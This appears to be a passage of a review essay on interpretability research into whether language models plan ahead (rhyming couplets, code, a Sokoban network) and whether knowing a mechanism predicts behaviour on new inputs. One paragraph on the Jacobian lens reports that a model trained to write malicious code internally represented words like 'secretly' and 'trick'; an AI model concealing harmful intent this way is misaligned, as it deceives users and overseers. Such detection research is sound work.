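This is evidence of backward planning, but the test doesn't show how early in the line the planning begins. "Bathed in a golden" suggests "light", so a model could have started preparing for that word only a few words before the end. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B, one of Google's open models, that carry information about the rhyme into the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near its end.

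The steering vectors may carry some meaning as well as sound. Words that end in "-ight" include "night", "light" and "bright", so a vector averaged over lines ending in such words might make the model write about light as well as use the rhyme. The middle of the line could then suit the last word even if the model had not planned that word.

The two sets of results may therefore describe much the same behaviour. Maar and colleagues' test can detect preparation in the last few words, while the Qwen-3 experiments tested whether the line became better suited to its new rhyme and found little difference.

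### Which models use the line break?

Intervening at the line break is more informative than intervening at the last word of the first line. The last word's activations would include information about its sound, and therefore about the rhyme, even if the model did nothing to prepare for the next line. A line break has no sound, so the model must have moved any rhyme information there.

Ma and Rui looked for information about an upcoming rhyme in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. For ordinary prose, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

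They then used activation patching to test whether the models used the information that the probes could read. They paired poems that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one poem's run into the other's. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one token.

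| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In the other ten models tested, patching the line break changed between 0% and 7% of the rhymes. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also had the information there, but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

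In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Patching the line break at layer 33 alone changed 63% of the rhymes. Most of this effect depends on five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing only the outputs of those heads produced 73% of the effect, and a stricter test, which changed only what the heads read from the last word, produced 90%. These figures are imprecise because they come from just five pairs of poems, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

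This is weaker evidence of planning than Haiku's "rabbit" feature. Three of the five heads give at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line, so they may only be copying its sound to the line break. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, so their results don't show whether the model had already selected "night" or only the sound "-ight". A model could carry the sound forward and select the word only when it had to write it.

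### Testing Haiku's result on small models

Jacopin tried to find out which parts of the Haiku result hold in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The study combined these models with publicly available transcoders in seven ways and tested three claims separately:

1. An edit to the features for rhyming words works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break before the new line.
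3. The line break contains features for the planned word.

The first claim held in all seven combinations, but at a different position. The edit worked only at or just before the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write the rhyming word. It made the new word likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, raising the word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85.

Random edits also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, although the effect was much smaller. This makes sense, because an edit there can influence the next word directly, while the effect of an earlier edit has to pass through more of the network. A graph that shows an effect at only one position is therefore evidence of planning only if that position is well before the word.

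The evidence did not support the other two claims. Features associated with the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line, and editing the line break didn't affect the rhyme.

The prompts in these first tests ended just before the rhyming word, so the models had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore repeated the experiment with prompts that ended at the line break, which made each model write a whole line. In one combination, adding a feature for "around" put that word at the start of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ended with the original rhyme. In Haiku, by contrast, a word added at the line break usually appeared at the end of the line.

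Steering appeared to raise the number of lines with the new rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines only repeated "around", the word Jacopin had added. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number with the new rhyme fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin made this recount after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but every way of counting led to the same conclusion.

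All of these experiments depend on finding the right features. Jacopin's last test avoided that problem by patching all the activations at the line break, in every layer, between poems that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activations at the line break did differ between the poems, so they contained information about the earlier word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

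Jacopin calls the second and third claims "not recovered" rather than "refuted". Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models, so the results are not evidence about Haiku itself. Jacopin also started the search with features that directly promote a word in the output, whereas Anthropic's researchers worked backwards from a finished line to the features that had led to it. Jacopin's method could easily miss a feature that represents a planned word without immediately promoting it. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin kept this as the simplest explanation but stopped presenting it as a finding, because it rests on a failure to find a plan.

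In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on the original carrot couplet. They counted a feature for a future word as evidence of planning only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token between that and the future word, and removed the future word from the output. The model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word.

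### Why the results disagree

Scale explains part of the disagreement. Larger Qwen-3 models do better on the "a" or "an" test, and the studies that most clearly failed to find planned rhymes used models much smaller than Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of predicting text. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. Even if a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might encourage planning more, but this is still a hypothesis.

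But size can't be the whole explanation. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, while Ma and Rui found almost no effect there in Llama-3.1-70B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters as Gemma2 9B. The positive result for Gemma3 27B is fairly secure, since two teams found it independently and Ma and Rui got it with both patching and steering.

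Something about the Gemma models' design or training may therefore matter. One known difference is that Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. That difference can't be enough on its own, because Gemma-3-12B also separates them and doesn't use the line break.

The choice of tool can also change the result. When Jacopin used the same procedure with different transcoders, the relative size of the largest effect varied more than a millionfold, mostly because of the transcoder rather than the model. Steering without transcoders has a related problem. The length of the steering vector ranged from 4.0 in a small Llama model to 116.1 in a small Gemma model, so multiplying both by 1.5 gives edits of very different sizes.

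These tools might also fail to detect a plan that exists. Features may miss it, as they may have done in half of Haiku's poems. Patching avoids that problem at a single position because it replaces everything the model has computed there. However, Maar and colleagues suggest that steering at the line break works slightly less well than steering at the last word because some information about the rhyme bypasses the line break. A model might also choose its rhyme after writing a few words, and a test at the line break would miss that plan.

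For most of the open models, the evidence fits a late choice of rhyme word, with a little local preparation, better than a plan for the whole line. Haiku remains the best example of a model choosing a particular word before it starts the line. These rhyme experiments cover only Haiku and open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 do.

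### Planning in code and answers

Rhyme might be a special case, so researchers have also looked for planned words in other kinds of text. Nainani and colleagues applied their three conditions to short programming problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found that the model sometimes plans and sometimes improvises, even within one program.

In one problem, the model had to arrange a list of digits to make the largest possible number. Its solution began by sorting the digits. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the name of the list, "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started a different program, never sorted the list and failed the tests.

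In another problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Without that feature, the model closed the bracket and left the rule out. This looks much like writing "an" before "accountant", since in both cases what the model writes first depends on something that comes later.

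A third case is less convincing. The model wrote a program to calculate a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature for "2" made it try a different, incorrect method. But the researchers traced that feature back to the first layer at the word "find" in the task description. At that point the model had done very little computation and may not yet have processed the words specifying what to find. The feature clearly affected the program, but it is hard to see how it could already represent a plan to use this formula.

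These are selected examples, and the definition excludes some possible plans. For example, if the future word already appears in the prompt, Nainani and colleagues don't count the case for or against planning, because the model might only be attending to the earlier occurrence.

Maar and colleagues found a simpler kind of planning when models answered questions. They steered activations at the end of a question from one answer towards another, for example from "eye" to "heart". All 23 models then shifted from "an" towards "a" before they wrote the noun. This is compatible with the finding that only the largest Qwen-3 model reliably writes "an" when it should, because a model can shift its probabilities in the right direction and still usually choose the wrong article.

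The attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contributed little when the same model answered questions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* likewise reports different mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets. Models seem to learn separate ways of planning for different tasks, so finding one of them doesn't show that a model can plan in general.

Other evidence relies on decoding alone. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) asked a Llama and a Qwen model to generate random samples and predicted later outputs from earlier activations. The predictions were much worse for outputs further ahead, but improved as the model's own outputs accumulated in the prompt. The paper treats this as planning, but the earlier outputs may simply have made the later ones easier to predict, as with the model that counts in twos.

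### Words a model never writes

A model may also use an unspoken word in its reasoning without intending to write it. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a tool for finding such words, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the model's output, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ, it calculates

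*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ℓ

Here *h*ℓ is the list of activations in layer ℓ, *h*_final is the list in the last layer at the same token or a later one, and the average covers a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying a new set of activations by *J*ℓ, then applying the model's usual output step, ranks the words that those activations tend to make the model say.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens detects, the models still wrote fluently and understood their input, but had difficulty with more complex reasoning that they didn't write down. This is causal evidence that language models use unspoken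 concepts to reach their answers, including in tasks much more complicated than finding a rhyme.

The lens gives less direct evidence of planning because it averages over many prompts, so it detects words that a model could say in a suitable context, whether or not the model will say them in this one. For example, "halfway" describes how far the model has got with a task and isn't a word it is about to write.

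## Does knowing the mechanism predict behaviour on new inputs?

Researchers can find a plan in a network's activations without learning anything that helps them predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The argument for studying mechanisms assumes that knowing the mechanism does help. The best test is to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs before anyone has tried them. An explanation made after the result is weaker evidence, because people can often find something in a network that fits what they already know it did.

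### Larger levels for the Sokoban network

The original Sokoban network could not run on a larger board. Its recurrent layers can handle any size because they apply the same small kernels at every square, but its final layers accept only the activations of a ten-by-ten grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with simple probes that read the next move at every square and a formula that combines these readings into a single move. They fitted the replacement on 3,000 levels of ordinary size and left the recurrent layers unchanged. On medium levels, the replacement predicted the original network's next move 77.9% of the time.

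They then tried the modified network on a public collection of levels. It solved 64 of 484 levels with both sides longer than ten squares (13%), 38 of 203 with one side longer than ten (19%), and 221 of 486 that fit within the original size (45%). One solved level measures 13 by 17 squares. The recurrent layers were never trained on boards this big, so what they learned is not tied to a ten-by-ten grid.

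These percentages don't isolate the effect of size. The collection differs from the training levels in other ways, such as having levels with more than four boxes, and the new output layer makes its own mistakes. The network did best on sets that people also find easy, such as one made for children. On most sets, a few thinking steps helped and further steps did not, although one level needed 128.

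To test length separately, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels, in which the player takes boxes from the left side to the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is long but straightforward. The network solved every such level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on levels of 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole path.

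Someone who knew only that the network plans would probably have expected it to solve the 16-by-16 level, which has the same kind of route as the 15-by-15 one. If the plan had only needed more time to grow, more thinking steps should have helped.

### Strengthening the kernels

The later study of the weights suggested a different cause. The network extends a trail by copying activation from square to square, and a long trail may become too weak to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy keeps 90% of the previous square's strength and that the network loses any trail weaker than 5% of its starting strength. The trail then reaches 28 squares, and waiting longer doesn't extend it. Making the weights 10% larger raises the 90% to 99%, and the trail reaches 298 squares. The real network is more complicated, but the example shows how a small change in the weights could greatly extend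 a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried such a change by multiplying the network's recurrent kernels by 1.2. Without further training, the network solved the 16-by-16 zig-zag level and similar ones up to 25 by 25. The path in a zig-zag level grows roughly in proportion to the board's area, so the path in the 25-by-25 level was nearly three times as long as in the 15-by-15 level. With a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, also without further training.

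The researchers had discovered the original limit by testing, and the explanation came afterwards. That explanation led to the correct prediction that stronger kernels would support longer plans. But this prediction was about an altered network, so it doesn't show that anyone could have worked out from the weights that the unaltered network would fail at 16 by 16. The account of the kernels explains why larger weights should help, but doesn't give the size at which the network will fail.

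The results with larger weights also provide little evidence about general playing strength. A zig-zag level requires a long route but hardly any choice between routes. Larger weights might cause new mistakes on levels where the network has to abandon a bad route.

### Models that agree in training and differ afterwards

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested the assumption more directly. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using examples that fit two different rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the way. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length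 *n*, the rules are:

Counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

Nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like `(()())`, or neither, like `(()))`, so either rule would earn a perfect score on the training data. The test strings, such as `))((`, satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues trained models with different numbers of layers and attention heads, and different amounts of weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. For each combination, they trained 15 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string.

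Of the models tested, 66 accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, roughly as the nesting rule requires. Many of the others fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could change the share of strings a model rejected by more than 90 percentage points. The training score and training data therefore did not determine how a model behaved on new strings, which is consistent with the argument for studying mechanisms.

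Eighteen of the one-layer models followed a third rule on the test strings, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the strings a model should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that these models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had been trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts of a network. Someone who studied only how these models handle familiar strings could correctly identify the rule they use there and still wrongly predict how they handle the test strings.

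### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked at which brackets each model attended to when it gave its answer. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Only the nesting rule needs this distinction, so the researchers expected models with such a head to follow that rule on new strings. They looked for these heads using only familiar strings.

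This worked fairly well for the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head, so a model could still follow the nesting rule without one.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues fitted predictors on some models and applied them to others. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

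| Information used | Other models, chosen at random | Models with an unseen combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictors had already seen models with the same settings, the settings predicted the rule better than the attention patterns did. The attention patterns were more useful only when the settings were new. That is often true of a new model, but a score of 0.73 leaves a lot of uncertainty.

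A second task gave similar results. Li and colleagues analysed 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. On the training sentences, the rules "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front" gave the same questions. They differ on sentences like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which the first rule wrongly turns into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to use the correct rule on new ones, and this predictor scored 0.76.

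### When a part predicts a rule without supporting it

The obvious explanation is that the bracket heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the attention patterns, making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. If so, models without these patterns should follow the rule less.

Removing the patterns made models follow the nesting rule less if, on the test strings, their heads attended mainly to the positions that broke the rule, and more if their heads attended mainly to the remaining positions. The second kind of head was just as good a sign of the nesting rule, even though it worked against the rule. When Li and colleagues instead grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. In the question task, removing the relevant heads made almost no difference.

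A part of a network can therefore help predict a behaviour without causing it, just as a gene for one trait can help predict another. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their earlier Sokoban probes had also relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, so the effect on familiar strings was a poor guide to the effect on new ones.

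Causal methods can mislead about behaviour on new inputs because researchers usually carry out ablations on familiar ones. Suppose a model has two parts that can detect bad nesting, and one of them works only on familiar strings. If an experimenter removes the other part, the model still handles familiar strings correctly, so the removed part looks unimportant. But the model may depend on it completely for new strings. Li and colleagues think backup mechanisms of this kind may explain their result.

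*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a language model. A feature for refusing requests, found using chat-formatted text, failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Similarly, although clearing the Sokoban network's non-path channels did fairly little harm on medium levels, those channels might matter much more on a larger board.

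Correlations also have the practical disadvantage of requiring many models. Li and colleagues could check that their heads predicted the nesting rule because they had hundreds of similar models and could measure how each behaved on the new strings. Training all of them took only about 25 hours on a modern AI chip. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a frontier language model, so anyone studying a single large model has to rely more on interventions.

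### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a single model's answers would be correct after they changed its inputs in ways that shouldn't matter. Their main experiments used five tasks and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters.

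One task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that language models do this by working out whether the answer is the first name or the second. Huang and colleagues located the activations that represent this position.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, copies these activations from a new sentence into several sentences that the model is known to complete correctly. If the model answered the new sentence with the first name, the copied activations should make it choose the first name in the other sentences too. If they do so consistently, the model probably reached its answer by the usual method, and the answer is likely to be right. The method estimates the probability of an answer *Y* given the copied variable *V* by averaging over the other contents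 *B* of the sentences:

*P*(*Y* | *V*) = E_B[*P*(*Y* | *V*, *B*)]

Value probing, the second method, trains a linear probe to read the variable from the model's activations. When the probe gives "first" and "second" similar probabilities, the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong. This takes much less computation than the first method because it doesn't require running the model on other sentences.

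Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations chosen without regard to their causal role. The table shows five of the ten changes they tested. The scores are interpreted as before, but here they measure how well each method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and 0.5 is still equivalent to guessing.

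| Task and change | Correct answers, before and after | Counterfactual simulation (better of two versions) | Best method that ignores the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, with names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Checking a price range, with another currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Recalling facts, with different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.931 | 0.858 |
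| Multiple-choice exam, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Following an instruction, with greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Its advantage was largest where researchers knew the most about how the model solves the task. The gain was small on the exam, whose questions range from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. Value probing was usually less accurate than counterfactual simulation. On unchanged exam questions, the model's own confidence did slightly better than either new method.

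Some early-layer activations had a strong causal effect on the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's activations on the new input. It can help identify a particular answer that may be wrong, but it doesn't predict which kinds of input will cause errors. The five tasks involve recalling facts, comparing numbers and following instructions, so they provide little evidence about planning.

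### Algorithms that fail in different places

Other networks can also learn different procedures for the same training task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that language models trained to keep track of a changing state learned one of two algorithms, which generalised differently. As with the brackets, knowing which algorithm a model has learned gives researchers information about its behaviour on new inputs that its training score doesn't.

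*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson et al., 2024) reports that maze-solving networks could solve larger mazes than those in their training data but performed less well under other changes. Taufeeque and colleagues cite the paper as arguing that networks of this type generalise poorly and don't implement correct algorithms.

One maze network works by filling in dead ends, which helps explain how both results could occur. The method works in a maze of any size as long as there is just one route. If the maze contains a loop, neither side of the loop is a dead end, so the method leaves both open and doesn't choose between them. Someone who knew the method could predict that a loop would cause trouble and a bigger maze would not, while someone who knew only that the network had succeeded on bigger mazes might expect it to handle loops too.

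Similarly, the Sokoban network's success on some larger boards is evidence that its kernels work at different board sizes, but it gives little evidence about how the network would respond to other changes.

### What "it plans" predicts by itself

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained an image network of the kind that Guez and colleagues had used for comparison. They could read its future box moves from its activations about as well as they could for the Sokoban network, with probe scores of 84.5% and 86.4%. Yet it solved 59% of medium levels, while the Sokoban network solved 77%. They tested the two probes on different sets of levels, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, no one could have predicted the difference in performance from finding a readable plan in both networks.

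The length of the plan is more useful for predicting behaviour on new inputs. In the one-layer version of the Sokoban network, the probe predicted box movements well in the short term but less well further ahead. This network also did much worse on levels that require long plans. The failure on zig-zag levels shows the same limit more precisely.

A useful prediction also depends on what the network uses its plan for and how it evaluates the result. We can't tell just from knowing that a network plans or searches that the Sokoban network can choose the longer of two routes, or that KataGo misjudges large rings of stones. A prediction based on the chess network's look-ahead will fail on many sacrifices unless it accounts for the network's preference for safe play.

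Knowing only that a network plans allows just a rough prediction of its behaviour on new inputs. A planner's performance should drop less than a greedy network's when the obvious move becomes harmful, provided that the consequences fall within its planning horizon and it evaluates them correctly. Predicting where it will fail requires knowing its horizon, its transition model, how it evaluates outcomes and anything that can override the plan.

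Knowing a model's mechanism can also help predict its behaviour when it doesn't plan. The bracket models don't plan in any useful sense, but if we know that one strictly follows the counting rule, we can predict all its answers. The evidence that details of a procedure can predict behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the most important detail is whether the model plans or follows heuristics.

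The weights of a network are already a complete description of what it will do, but using them to predict its behaviour means running the network. An explanation saves work only if it is much simpler than the network and still accurate on the inputs that matter. The account of the Sokoban network is simpler, but what it leaves out may affect the network's behaviour on unfamiliar levels.

### The alternative of testing more widely

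For the bracket models, testing behaviour takes less work than studying attention and is more accurate. If a model follows one of the three rules exactly, two well-chosen strings are enough to show which one.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `))((` | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Accept |

Many models follow a rule only approximately, so testing them properly takes more strings. Li and colleagues used 1,000, which is still very few for such small models. It is hard to know which strings to try, and the attention method didn't avoid this problem, because the researchers had to know the nesting rule to recognise the relevant heads. Their general attention statistics didn't depend on that rule, but the predictor that used them had to be trained on models whose behaviour on the test strings was already known.

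The Sokoban results support the same conclusion. Testing the network on a series of zig-zag levels revealed its limit, while studying its weights required people to inspect all 96 channels by hand. The study of the weights added a likely reason for the failure and a way to extend the limit without retraining. Testing is therefore the better way to find out whether the network can solve a certain kind of level, but studying the weights may be more useful for fixing a failure.

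Testing has clearer disadvantages when nobody knows the right answers or when failures are very rare. Huang and colleagues' methods can estimate whether an answer is correct without an answer key for the new inputs. But counterfactual simulation with ten comparison sentences takes about ten times as much computation as producing the answer, and researchers must have already worked out the relevant mechanism. Value probing takes only about half as much computation as producing the answer, but is less reliable.

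Lee and colleagues argue that studying a model's internals should complement behavioural tests, partly by suggesting what to test. They say claims about mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing on prediction. That seems too harsh given the results for brackets and questions, though those results came from small models and tasks with known rules.

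Studying a model's internals has led to at least one correct prediction about its behaviour. According to Li and colleagues, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) used attention patterns in a counting task to predict a specific way the model would fail, then confirmed it with a kind of visual illusion. The internal evidence narrowed down what to test, and the model's behaviour showed whether the prediction was right.

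None of these studies tests whether knowing how a frontier language model plans would predict its behaviour in new situations. The Sokoban network is tiny, the largest bracket models have only about 153,000 weights, and Huang and colleagues mainly used a fairly small language model on tasks that need little planning. Li and colleagues expect their kind of analysis to be harder in larger models, where a single attention head tends to matter less.
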